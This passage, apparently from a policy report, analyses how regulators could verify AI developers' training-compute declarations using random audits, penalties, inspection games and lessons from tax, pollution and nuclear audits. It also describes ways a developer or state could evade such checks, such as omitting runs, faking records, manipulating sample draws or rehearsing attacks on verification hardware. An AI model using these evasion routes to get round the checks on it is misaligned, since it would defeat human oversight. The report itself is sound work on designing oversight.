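Prizes that large attract people who want to win them without checking anything. Teutsch and Reitwießner call the prizes the system's "Achilles' heel", since a solver could tip off a friend that an error is coming. Landis worries that only the project's own foundation would plant errors, so challengers would learn to check only the foundation's claims. Li asks who would get the prize. If only the first finder does, challengers have to race each other. If every finder does, the system has to raise the money,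 probably by issuing new tokens at its users' expense. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes dropping the planted errors and jackpots and having several solvers each submit an answer. This removes the option of doing nothing but multiplies the cost of the computation.

A regulator could test an auditor by having a developer put a few wrong entries in the records the auditor receives, then seeing whether the auditor reports them. The entries would go in those records because the regulator could hardly ask the developer to file a false legal declaration. The developer would have to keep the test secret from an auditor it may be paying. Landis suggests hiding rewards that only a proper search would find, which needs no false claim but still requires someone to hide them.

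### Attention tests

An attention test makes challengers prove that they know the right answer even when nobody has lied. In Mamageishvili and Felten's version, the declarer publishes a puzzle before revealing its result. Each challenger combines the puzzle with its own secret key and the result it has computed, and must post a short reply if the outcome falls below a set threshold. A challenger that doesn't have the result can't tell whether a reply is due, and loses its deposit if it guesses wrong.

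Conway and colleagues show that challengers will always check if the probability of having to reply, multiplied by the fine for failing, exceeds the cost of checking. In their example, running a model costs $0.001, the probability is 0.1% and the fine is about $1. The test itself adds $0.002 per request, which is twice the cost of running the model and as much as OpenAI charged at the time for the same amount of text, though they call it very low. For a $100,000 check with a 1% chance of having to reply, the fine would have to exceed $10 million.

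*Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) describes a cheaper test for rollups. The blockchain occasionally picks one challenger, who must quickly supply the two hashes directly below the root of the Merkle tree for the latest state. With ten challengers, a checking cost of about 14 cents per ten-minute period and a fine of $498, the system needs to run a test in only 0.28% of periods, so each challenger would be tested about every 25 days.

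These tests show that a challenger has the answer, but the challenger may have got it from someone else. A dishonest declarer could give its false result to lazy challengers, who would all pass. The tests also work only if challengers can compute the answer, which outsiders can't do for a private training run.

A regulator could test an appointed auditor in a similar way. In *VeriLLM* (2025), a protocol for checking the output of language models, verifiers must commit to their results before they learn which parts the system will examine. An auditor who re-runs part of a training run could give the regulator a fingerprint of the result before seeing the developer's snapshot. The auditor would then hand over the result itself, and the regulator could compare it with the snapshot, allowing for small differences between honest runs. An auditor who had skipped the work would not have a result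 close to the right one when the fingerprint was due.

*It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) proposes another remedy, peer prediction, which pays people according to how their reports compare with each other's. Auditors could undermine it by all agreeing to report that nothing was wrong, so a regulator would have to keep them from coordinating.

### Random sampling instead of open challenge

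Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, do without volunteer challengers. After one server answers a request, their protocol sometimes picks a second server at random to repeat the work. If the answers differ, the whole network votes on who was wrong. Honesty is the best strategy for every server if the probability of a second run is greater than:

c / ((1 − r)(R + S))

If the fine is 150 times the cost of running the model, the payment for the job is 1.2 times that cost and a cheat controls 10% of the network, the protocol needs to repeat only 0.735% of requests. For an optimistic system with the same payment and fine, and a net reward of 100 times the cost for a successful challenge, the calculated rate of undetected fraud is 0.98% of requests. Someone making 50 requests a day would receive a fraudulent answer about every two days.

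The 0.735% figure depends on a cheat gaining very little, in this model only the payment for work it didn't do. Landis considers random checks where the prize can be much larger, and finds that the probability of a check must exceed G/(G + S), where G is the prize and S is the stake. If the prize is 24 times the stake, 96% of claims must be checked, which saves very little. In the compute example with a $10 million bond, the share is just over half. The challenger's equilibrium checking rate has the same formula, but here a rule fixes the rate in advance, so checking continues even after lying stops.

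Each of Zhang and Wang's servers also needs a copy of the model and the input. A developer would be unlikely to give its unreleased model and training data to a network of strangers, so a compute declaration needs a checker who has access by the developer's consent or by law.

### Who could challenge a compute declaration

Rivals have the expertise to check a declaration and often a motive, since a competitor that avoids safety duties may save time and money. They can estimate a model's training compute from its apparent size, its speed, and news about chip purchases and data centres. But these estimates are rough, and the European Commission already allows an error of 30% either way. Rivals can't see the training logs that would confirm the true figure. A rival that understates its own compute also has a reason not to draw attention to the practice.

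Rivals may also make accusations without checking anything. Landis's model includes this option, as does Liu and Zeng's. Liu and Zeng explain that it rarely pays on a rollup, where the challenger must find and prove the error, but it can pay where an authority does the checking. A company could then file a complaint at little cost and leave the regulator to investigate its competitor. The EU's requirement that complaints give reasons provides some protection, as would a penalty for groundless complaints.

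Customers see only a model's outputs. Zhang and Wang observe that users struggle to notice when a server has substituted a similar but weaker model. They would find it even harder to tell whether training took 8 × 10²⁴ or 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, and most would lose nothing if the developer had declared the wrong figure. In the game, c is very high for them and L is close to zero.

Cloud providers can check a customer's chip-hours almost for free from billing records, but they usually can't check what the chips were computing or what the customer ran elsewhere. A provider that reports a customer could lose far more in business than it would gain from any likely reward. Li notes that parties who can monitor at no cost end up as trusted authorities, and a regulator that relied on cloud records would have to trust the providers in this way.

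Staff know the most, and an engineer may even know about a training run that appears in no declaration. Engineers can report fraud without repeating any computation, but they may lose their jobs or careers by doing so. Protection and rewards for whistleblowers would make them more willing to speak up. Even so, a developer can limit how much each employee knows, and a regulator can't choose which declarations whistleblowers will examine.

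An appointed auditor, whether a regulator's own staff or an outside firm, can have the right to see private logs, snapshots and data under a duty of confidentiality, which the other candidates lack. This is the main reason to appoint auditors instead of letting anyone challenge a declaration. Open challenge makes sense on a rollup because anyone can download the inputs, but when only a few people may see them, objections from everyone else are mostly guesses.

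Appointing auditors also avoids free-riding, because one auditor is responsible for each declaration and earns a fee whether or not it finds anything. But the auditor can save money by checking badly, which is the problem Truebit's designers saw in paying for checks. The regulator could have a second auditor repeat a few checks without warning the first, and make the first forfeit its fee if it had missed something obvious. The auditor's contract or the law should also set the number of checks, because an auditor free to choose would have less reason to check as developers became more honest.

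## How many random checks and how large a penalty deter a false report?

Suppose a developer backs its compute declaration with a log of a million records, each describing what certain chips did for an hour, and 1% of the records are false. An auditor who checks 300 records chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. Whether that chance deters the developer depends on what it would gain from the lie and what it would lose if caught.

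### The sampling formula

If a share p of the records is false, a randomly chosen record is true with probability 1 − p. Two random records are both true with probability (1 − p)², and n records are all true with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor finds nothing only if all n are true, so the detection probability P is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Records checked | Detection probability if 1% are false | Detection probability if 0.1% are false |
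|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% |

As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of detection takes about 3/p checks.

The formula does not depend on the total number of records. If 1% are false, a random record has a 1% chance of being false whether the log has ten thousand entries or ten million. In a very small log, the auditor does slightly better than the formula predicts, because each true record checked and set aside raises the share of false ones among the rest. With 1,000 records, ten of them false, 300 checks find at least one false record 97.2% of the time.

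But 1% of a large fleet is a lot of compute. A fleet of 100,000 H100 chips provides 876 million GPU-hours a year, and a training run at the EU threshold needs about 5.6 million, or 0.64% of them. If the developer logged that run as customer inference, in records of equal size, the auditor would need about 470 checks for a 95% chance of finding part of it. In a fleet of a million chips, the same run uses 0.064% of the year's GPU-hours, and the auditor would need about 4,700 checks. So the number of checks grows with the fleet if the regulator wants to detect a fixed amount of compute rather than a fixed share.

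The cost of an audit then depends heavily on the size of each record. If a record covers one GPU-hour and the auditor repeats all the work in it, 4,700 checks take 4,700 GPU-hours, which cost about $9,400 at $2 an hour, plus the cost of setting up each check. If a record covers 1,000 GPU-hours, the same number of checks takes 4.7 million GPU-hours, nearly as much as the hidden run itself. Smaller records make audits cheaper, but the developer has to store more of them.

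### When the formula overstates the odds

A training run that the developer left out of the log has no chance of selection, however many checks the auditor makes.

The formula also assumes that every check is reliable. If 1% of records are false and a check recognises a false one only half the time, 300 checks will catch at least one false record 78% of the time instead of 95%, and the auditor needs about 600 checks to get back to 95%. Adding checks compensates in this way only if the failures are independent. If the developer has found a way to fake records that always passes, even 10,000 checks will not catch it. A regulator that thinks there is a 20% chance of this should not assume a detection probability above 80%.

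This worry is realistic. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya designs a way for rival states to check each other's AI data centres. An attacker, Cankaya notes, could practise in secret on a replica of the equipment and then use only the attacks that worked.

A check can also fail a true record by mistake. If this happens to one true record in 1,000, an audit of 300 records from an honest developer will raise at least one false alarm 26% of the time.

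### Drawing the sample fairly

A developer that knows which records the auditor will check can make those records true and falsify the rest. A developer that draws the random sample itself has nearly the same freedom, because it may be able to quietly repeat the draw until a sample passes. With 300 checks and 1% of records false, about one draw in 20 misses every false record, so this would take about 20 attempts.

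Federal rules require American water companies to check a random subset of the pipes they have listed as not being lead, and to report which version of the inventory the subset came from. But *Don't look now* (2026), a paper on funding for replacing lead pipes, points out that each company draws the subset itself, by "a random number generator or lottery method", and nobody outside the company can reproduce the draw. The state agency doesn't have the crews to dig up the pipes, but the company can do the digging as long as somebody else picks the addresses. An AI developer could likewise retrieve its own records, or even host the checks in its own data centre, if it had no say in the selection.

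For a fair draw, the developer can number its records and give the auditor a commitment to the whole list. A source that neither of them controls then publishes a random number, and a formula fixed in advance turns that number into a selection of records. Anyone who knows the length of the list can repeat the calculation. *Shelby* (2025), a design for a decentralised storage network, uses public random values from the Aptos blockchain in this way to decide which stored data each provider must prove it still has. The commitment has to come before the random number, because otherwise the developer could rearrange its list to keep the false records out of the sample.

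The auditor should count a missing record as a failed check, perhaps with a small allowance for genuine losses, set before the draw. Otherwise, a developer could report false records as lost and supply replacements. A sample of 300 from a log with 1% false records contains about three false ones, and if the developer could replace those three, it would pass every time. Similarly, a water company that can't get access to a pipe is allowed to pick another at random, which lets it avoid any address it doesn't want to dig up.

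### Sampling by record or by compute

Computing jobs vary enormously in size. Suppose a developer ran 10,000 jobs totaling ten million GPU-hours. Ten of them were large training jobs that took 400,000 GPU-hours each, and the developer lied about one of those ten. If every job is equally likely to be checked, 300 checks have only a 3% chance of including the false one. If the chance is proportional to GPU-hours, each draw has a 4% chance of selecting it, and 300 draws will almost certainly find it.

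Financial auditors have a similar problem because examining every transaction by hand would cost too much. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) gives some transactions a higher chance of selection than others. It reduces the manual work by using an AI system's predictions about which reported values are accurate, while allowing for errors in those predictions. A compute auditor could similarly use software to pick out suspicious records, as long as every other record kept some chance of selection.

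If checks are weighted by the compute the developer reports, the developer can make a 400,000-hour job a thousand times less likely to be checked by logging it as 400 hours. The auditor could instead pick a random chip and a random hour, then ask for the record that accounts for them. A job's chance of selection would then depend on how many chips it actually occupied and for how long. This method requires a reliable list of chips, which cloud invoices or an inspection of the building might provide.

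Sampling by record is still better for finding many small violations. If 1,000 of the jobs were false but took only ten hours each, they would make up 10% of the records and 0.1% of the compute. Three hundred checks by record would almost certainly find one, while 300 weighted by compute would find one 26% of the time. Missing them would hardly matter for a rule about total training compute.

### How large a penalty

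Let G again be the gain from an undetected lie, and let F be what the developer loses if the auditor catches it. F takes the place of the bond and includes fines, lost business and anything else that follows from being found out. Lying doesn't pay if the expected loss is at least as large as the expected gain:

P × F ≥ (1 − P) × G

Rearranged, this gives P ≥ G/(G + F), the same threshold that Landis found for random checks on rollups.

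The condition applies when a developer that gets caught also forfeits its gain. Often it won't. If a false declaration let a company release a model three months early, the company keeps the customers it won in those months. The condition is then P × F ≥ G, which adds exactly G to the required penalty. For a lie worth $10 million, the smallest penalties that deter are:

| Detection probability | Penalty needed if the developer forfeits the gain | Penalty needed if it keeps the gain |
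|---|---|---|
| 95.1% (300 checks, 1% false) | $0.5 million | $10.5 million |
| 63.4% (100 checks, 1% false) | $5.8 million | $15.8 million |
| 25.9% (300 checks, 0.1% false) | $28.6 million | $38.6 million |
| 9.5% (100 checks, 0.1% false) | $95 million | $105 million |

The developer also chooses how much to falsify. Suppose it gains $10 million by falsifying 1% of its records and $1 million by falsifying 0.1%, and forfeits the gain if caught. With 300 checks, a further penalty of $0.5 million deters the larger lie, but the smaller one requires $2.9 million because the auditor is much less likely to find it. For still smaller lies, the required penalty levels off at about $3.3 million, the gain from falsifying one record in 300.

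If the gain from lying is proportional to the share of records falsified, a fixed penalty deters lies of every size when it is at least the gain from falsifying 1/n of the records, where n is the number of random checks. Doubling the number of checks therefore halves the penalty needed. This does not hold when the gain comes all at once, as when a developer needs to hide only a little compute to get under a legal threshold.

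### Fewer checks and heavier fines

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated offenders as people who break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. A regulator can reduce that expected gain by catching more offenders or by punishing them more harshly. Catching them takes staff and equipment, while a fine costs society very little because the money goes to somebody else. This suggests checking rarely and fining heavily. Catching half of all lies and fining each one caught $20 million creates an expected fine of $10 million per lie, the same as catching one in 20 and fining $200 million.

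In Becker's model, these two policies deter equally well only if the offender is indifferent to risk. Someone who dislikes risk fears the rare $200 million fine more, while someone who enjoys risk worries more about the higher chance of getting caught. Becker cites two studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, which found that the chance of conviction usually had more effect than the severity of punishment, and infers that the offenders enjoyed risk. The studies cover crimes such as burglary and car theft, so they are weak evidence of how a company's board would respond.

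Heavy fines are also limited by what a company can pay. If a start-up with $50 million faces a $200 million fine, the effective fine, F, is only $50 million. To deter a lie that gains the start-up $10 million, which it keeps even if caught, the regulator would have to detect 20% of lies instead of 5%. Small developers may therefore need more checking than large ones, unless they post a bond or buy insurance.

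### Which reports to check

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied a contract between someone who knows how well a business has done and an investor who can find out only by paying for an audit. If the investor must either always or never audit a given report, the best contract resembles a bond. The business pays a fixed sum when it does well, and the investor always audits when the business reports that it can't afford to pay that sum.

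Townsend then showed that auditing every bad report is more checking than necessary. Under that rule, a business that has done well is strictly better off telling the truth, so the audit rate can fall somewhat below 100% before lying becomes attractive. The saving can leave both sides better off. Townsend assumed that audits never make mistakes and that both sides know the true odds of an audit. A public random draw would come close to meeting the second assumption for a developer and its auditor.

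For compute declarations with a legal threshold, the equivalent of a bad report is a figure below the threshold. A developer that declares a figure above it gains no exemption, so the auditor can concentrate on the others. Similarly, Border and Sobel's *Samurai Accountant* (1987) found that when an authority collects payments from people whose wealth it doesn't know, the best schemes audit those who report little wealth more often than those who report a lot. Every figure below the compute threshold brings the same exemption, so every one needs a real chance of being checked. If the auditor checked only declarations just under a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer that meant to lie would declare 10²⁴.

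Border and Sobel's schemes also give a rebate after an audit. Later work on taxes and insurance similarly found that, under very general conditions, it is best to audit some reports at random and reward people found to have told the truth. A regulator could provide this reward by refunding part of a filing fee. The refund would give honest developers less reason to resent an audit and slightly increase what dishonest developers stand to lose.

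### Why it helps to commit to a rate

If an auditor decides each time whether to check, some lying always persists, as in the equilibrium described for challengers. In that example, the gain from lying and the bond were each $10 million, the challenger checked half of all declarations, and the developer lied in 5% of them. If the regulator instead commits to checking 51%, each lie loses the developer $200,000 on average. The developer therefore stops lying, and the regulator pays for only slightly more checks.

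Game theorists call this inspector leadership. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to arms-control problems of the 1960s and shows how an inspector can lead by announcing a strategy and sticking to it. Sticking to it is harder than announcing it, because a programme that no longer finds any lies is an easy target for budget cuts. A public draw helps because outsiders can count how many checks the regulator was supposed to make and how many it made.

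Such a programme is easy to misjudge. In July 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that ticket inspectors on the city's public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, calculated that passengers have no reason to dodge the fare if the chance of a check is at least the fare divided by the fine, which is one trip in 20 when the fine is 20 times the fare. Munich was checking at about the rate needed to deter fare-dodging.

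In Avenhaus's equilibrium, the fines exactly cover the cost of the checks. In Munich they fell short, partly because regular fare-dodgers recognised the inspectors and avoided them, so the checks were not really random. But fines are a poor measure of success, because inspectors would collect none if every passenger expected a check and paid the fare.

Commitment also helps when honest parties suffer from false alarms. In Avenhaus's arms-control model, an inspector facing an honest state would rather not inspect, since an inspection can only produce a false alarm that hurts both sides. Full compliance is therefore not an equilibrium if the two sides choose at the same time. But an inspector that always inspects, and announces in advance how sensitive its tests will be, can make compliance the state's best choice.

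False alarms also raise the penalty needed, because they impose costs on honest developers. If an honest developer has a 26% chance of a false alarm that costs it $2 million to clear up, the penalty in the first row of the table above, where the developer forfeits its gain, rises from $0.5 million to $1.1 million.

A fixed number of inspections creates another difficulty, because the inspected party can count them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) derives the best schedule for an inspector with fewer visits than periods to cover. With one visit in 12 months, and a penalty equal to the reward for a violation, the inspector should visit in each of the first 11 months with probability 1/13 and in the last month with probability 2/13. If the inspector can commit to this schedule, the inspected party complies until the visit. It can then commit violations for the rest of the year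 without facing another inspection.

Compute auditors can avoid much of this problem. Von Stengel's inspector detects a violation only by being present when it happens, but an auditor with commitments to a whole year of records can sample January's records in December. If the auditor samples at the end of the year and the developer has to keep the records until then, the developer can't safely lie at any point in the year.

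A promise to check is also credible only if the regulator has the budget to keep it. *Combatting Fraud in Artificial Currency Based Government Benefits Programs* (2024) distinguishes what an authority spends on audits from the budget it needs for people to believe in them, and counts the full budget as the cost. Even so, under at most a mild condition on the fine, audits cost no more in total than leaving the fraud alone. A regulator that promised 4,700 checks would need the staff and chips to carry them out, even if it expected to find no false reports.

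Governments often can't bind themselves in this way, because a later budget can undo the promise. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, show that a tax authority can get around this problem by handing audit policy to a manager whose pay depends only on public totals. In their model, this works as well as full commitment, and the government does worse if it keeps control and promises to hit the same totals itself. This is another argument for outside auditors of compute, so long as the regulator, not the developers, sets their incentives.

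### Cheats who fear being caught

All these calculations apply to a developer that would lie if it expected to get away with it, but would rather be honest than be found out. Cryptographers call such a party a covert adversary. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) introduced the idea as a middle ground between protocols that trusted everyone to follow the rules and protocols that protected against people who would do anything at all, which were too inefficient for most practical uses.

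Under Aumann and Lindell's definition, a protocol has deterrence factor ε, a number between 0 and 1, if the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. The guarantee has to apply to each attempt, not to the detection rate over all runs. As they explain in an earlier version of the paper, a party that cheats in 1% of runs can't be caught in more than 1% of all runs, however good the protocol is.

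One of their protocols is a spot-check. Two parties want to compute something from their private data, and one prepares an encrypted version of the computation for the other to run. The first party could cheat by preparing a version that computes something else, so it must supply ten copies. The second party opens nine at random to check them and runs the tenth. A cheat who corrupts one copy escapes detection only if that copy is the one left unopened, so ε, the chance of catching the cheat, is about 9/10. With two copies, it is 1/2.

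Under the strictest version of the definition, a cheat who gets caught also learns nothing from the attempt. Aumann and Lindell compare the weaker versions to letting bank robbers keep the money after their arrest. For a compute declaration, this difference corresponds to the extra $10 million in the table of penalties.

Aumann and Lindell think the model fits many companies and political bodies, because they can't risk the embarrassment of being caught. It also seems to fit a large AI developer that sells to banks and governments and needs investors to believe its accounts. It fits less well if the regulator keeps its findings confidential, because F then includes only the fine and not the embarrassment. A company about to run out of money may also decide that it has little to lose, and one that expects to dominate the market within a year may treat any likely fine as a business expense.

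Cankaya applies the model to states and assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its companies work together to cheat. Even they would want to stay hidden, so they have to avoid detection every time. If each violation has a 20% chance of discovery, a state that commits 20 independent violations escapes notice about 1% of the time, compared with 80% if it needs only one.

The assumption holds for a state that wants an agreement to last, perhaps because its rival is also holding back, but not for one that is ready to leave or believes one secret training run would give it a decisive lead. If the state would lose the gain when caught but values it at 99 times the worst sanction, deterring it takes a 99% chance of detection. When 1% of the records are false, only 459 checks are needed in theory, but in practice deterrence would also require near-certainty that the list of records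 is complete and that no method of faking them works.

A state may also hope to explain away a failed check. Cankaya points out that a mismatch can come from a deliberate violation, a software error or a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory, and that an inspector can't tell which from the mismatch alone. Cheats have less to fear if they can plausibly blame a malfunction, but an inspector that treats every malfunction as cheating will soon destroy the agreement. Aumann and Lindell avoid the problem by requiring that a protocol never accuse an honest party, but no physical inspection can guarantee that. Cankaya instead wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

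## What have random audits achieved in other fields?

Researchers have measured the effect of audits on taxpayers, village officials, town governments and factories. In each case audits reduced cheating, but some cheating continued even when people knew they would be audited. How much cheating fell depended on what auditors could check reports against, who paid the auditors, and whether anyone punished the cheats they found.

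### Danish taxes and the value of a second record

The Danish tax authority learns most people's income from third parties, such as employers and banks. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, by Henrik Kleven and colleagues, describes an experiment with a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The evasion rate was 0.3% for income that a third party had also reported and 37% for income that only the taxpayer had reported.

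Third parties reported 95% of all income, so these figures imply total evasion of roughly 2% of income. Almost nine-tenths of that evasion came from the 5% of income that third parties did not report.

The audits were random but the type of income was not, and self-employed people may differ from employees in other ways. Auditors also find less when they have no second record to check, so the true gap could be wider. The following year, the authority sent letters threatening an audit to a random selection of people in both groups. The earlier audits and the letters both led people to report more of the income that only they could report, and letters that stated a higher chance of an audit had a larger effect.

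A developer that rents its chips is like an employee, because the cloud provider keeps its own record of the hours. A developer that owns its data centres is more like a self-employed person. Its chip supplier knows how many chips it bought, and measurements of power or network traffic could give another rough record, but none of these would show how much computing went into a particular model. No outsider records how a company divides its chips between training, inference and safety work either, so allocation declarations are almost entirely self-reported.

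An employer also has a reason to report honestly, since hiding wages means giving up a tax deduction. Cloud providers lack a similar incentive.

### Indonesian roads

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 villages in Java that had received public money to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. The average project cost about $8,900. Before construction started, officials told 283 villages that the central government's audit agency would definitely audit them. The other villages faced the usual chance of about 4%. Olken randomised by subdistrict so that neighbouring villages would get the same treatment.

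To estimate how much money had gone missing, Olken used a team of engineers separate from the auditors. The engineers dug ten holes at random points in each finished road and measured the materials in them. The team also surveyed local prices and asked workers what the project had paid them. Some sand and gravel gets lost even when everybody is honest, so Olken built four short test roads to estimate the normal loss. On this measure, 27.7% of spending was missing in the villages without a promised audit and 19.2% in the villages with one.

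A lot of spending still went missing when an audit was certain, because what the auditors found was rarely enough to prosecute anyone. They found something wrong in 90% of the villages they visited, but most of it was poor paperwork, such as missing receipts or purchases without a proper tender. In the deterrence formula, the chance of an audit was 100%, but the chance of being caught and punished was much lower. Olken estimates that missing spending fell to about 6% in audited villages where the head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose.

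A compute auditor could easily end up with similar evidence. Missing logs and mismatched estimates look suspicious, but a developer can blame them on bad record-keeping. Counting missing records as failed checks would help with the logs.

The cheating was also concentrated in what was hardest to check. Villages reported prices accurately, and almost all the missing money came from overstating quantities. An auditor can easily ask a supplier what gravel costs, but has to dig up the road to measure how much gravel is in it. The auditors didn't examine hiring, and audited villages gave more jobs to relatives of the people in charge. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work than in other villages, a large increase given that only 30% of households had any. Olken leans towards seeing this as a substitute for theft, though the officials may just have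 wanted workers they trusted. A developer whose total compute is under audit could similarly start to misreport how it uses that compute.

Each audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468. But Olken compared a 4% chance of an audit with a 100% chance, so we can't tell from the experiment how well a 20% or 50% chance would have worked. Olken suspects that an intermediate rate might be even better value.

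The experiment also tested something closer to the open challenge that blockchains use. In some villages, Olken's team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained how they had spent the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but this had little effect on the total amount missing. Less wage money went missing, because workers had a personal interest in getting paid, but losses of money for materials didn't fall, since everyone would benefit from a better road and could leave the checking to others.

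Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, re-examined Olken's experiment and found that these efforts to involve villagers reduced missing spending only where there was no audit. They argue that people monitor less when they expect a competent official to do it. If the same is true of AI, appointing an auditor could make rivals and staff less likely to report what they know, and a regulator would need to keep encouraging them to do so.

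### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil chooses municipalities by lottery and audits how they spent federal money. *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, a summary from the Brazilian university IDP, counts 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. Some municipalities had more than one audit, so researchers can compare them with places that had no earlier audit.

Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced a municipality's later corruption by 8% and made legal action 20% more likely. The 8% is only the extra effect of having been audited. Municipalities that had never been audited also knew the lottery could pick them, so the programme as a whole may have reduced corruption by more than 8%.

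In Indonesia, where prosecutions were rare, the audits worked best when an election was near. In Brazil, Avis and colleagues attribute most of the fall in corruption to officials' fear of consequences other than losing an election. Developers don't face elections, so the Brazilian result is more relevant. It also suggests that a developer learns something from its first audit, presumably that the threat is real.

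### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that are likely to pollute heavily have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. An auditor that files a false report can lose its licence, and no auditor may work for the same factory more than three years in a row. But the factory chooses and pays the auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost an auditor about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

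Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half of the factories, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
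- Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated some readings at factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For fine particles in chimney smoke, the auditors there had reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit. The colleges found 59% of them over it. The auditors had mostly made up figures slightly below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention:

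| Share of particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | Auditors | Colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Factories under the old rules | 73% | 19% |
| Factories under the new rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and the same firm reported more pollution under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from the new rules attracting more honest firms.

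The factories responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest ones cleaned up their waste water. A few extremely high readings at factories under the old rules account for part of this, and capping them reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues think the readings were genuine, because those factories had a history of violations.

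However, the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator's penalties help to explain why. It threatened closure or cut off the utilities in under 10% of cases where a factory exceeded the limit by less than 50%, but in over 70% of cases where a factory exceeded it more than tenfold. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report and little reason to clean up.

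The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but it began at the same time for every factory under the new rules. The changes also depend on each other. An auditor can still profit from a reputation for leniency if factories choose their auditors, even when someone repeats a few readings. And if nobody repeats the readings, a well-paid auditor can collect the fee without doing the work.

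The plans for AI auditors look a lot like Gujarat's old rules. The White House accord and California's SB 813 both let a developer choose and pay its own auditor, so the developer could pick one known to be lenient and replace it the next year if it turned out to be strict. Gujarat also had a rule against false reports and could take away licences, but neither prevented widespread fabrication.

A regulator could copy the new rules fairly directly. It could charge every declarer a fee, assign the auditors itself, pay them enough to cover the chips they need, and have a second team repeat one check in five. Repeating a check should be easier for compute than for pollution. A factory's emissions can change in the ten days between two visits, so two honest teams may get different readings, whereas two auditors who re-run the same stretch of training should get nearly the same result. The second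 auditor would need its own legal access to the records.

Better auditors do much less to ensure that every factory files a report. In each year of the experiment, about 30% of the factories filed no audit report, although the regulator could close them for it. Some claimed to be exempt, some had closed, and others took the risk. The new rules made no clear difference to the share that filed. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old rules, highly polluting factories were less likely to file.

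### Random visits compared with targeted ones

The same researchers ran a second experiment in Gujarat at about the same time, using the regulator's own inspectors. They doubled the inspection rate at one group of factories and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). Compliance rose only slightly. In a 2014 version of the paper, they reported that these factories were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited, but that the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters.

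When the regulator chooses which factories to inspect, half get less than one inspection a year, while those it expects to be the dirtiest may get ten. Using a model based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues calculated that these chosen inspections led to three times as much clean-up as the same number of random ones would have, even though the regulator had poor information about which factories polluted most.

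This is good evidence against relying on random checks alone. The penalties again explain part of the result, because the regulator saved the harshest ones for extreme polluters, and a random visit seldom found one. Duflo and colleagues estimated in the 2014 version that an average inspection in the group with extra visits cost a factory about half as much as an ordinary one. Factories would have had more to fear from random visits if the regulator had also punished moderate violations.

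A compute auditor would also know less at first than Gujarat's regulator, which had years of inspection records. Developers can learn what makes an auditor suspicious and avoid it, but they can't avoid random checks this way. Random checks also let an auditor estimate how common false records are, which isn't possible from checking only suspicious ones. An auditor therefore needs to check some records at random as well as those that look suspicious.

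### Nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have the most experience of checking declarations by large organisations with secrets to protect. Nobody can measure how much cheating their inspections prevent, because there is no control group. But the system has run for about 60 years and has well-defined limits.

States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that they aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Verification covers all nuclear material in peaceful use in the country, according to the agency's glossary (IAEA, 2022). The state declares its stock and reports any changes. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat say these reports are due within 30 days after the end of the month in which the change took place.

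The main method of checking is material accountancy, which works like a warehouse inventory. The state and the agency divide a plant into areas with agreed measuring points. The amount in each area at the end of a period should be:

closing stock = opening stock + receipts − shipments

If an area starts with 500 kg of material, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, it should end up with 550 kg. If inspectors measure 548 kg, they have to judge whether measurement error could explain the 2 kg difference. Seals and cameras help them tell whether anyone moved material between visits.

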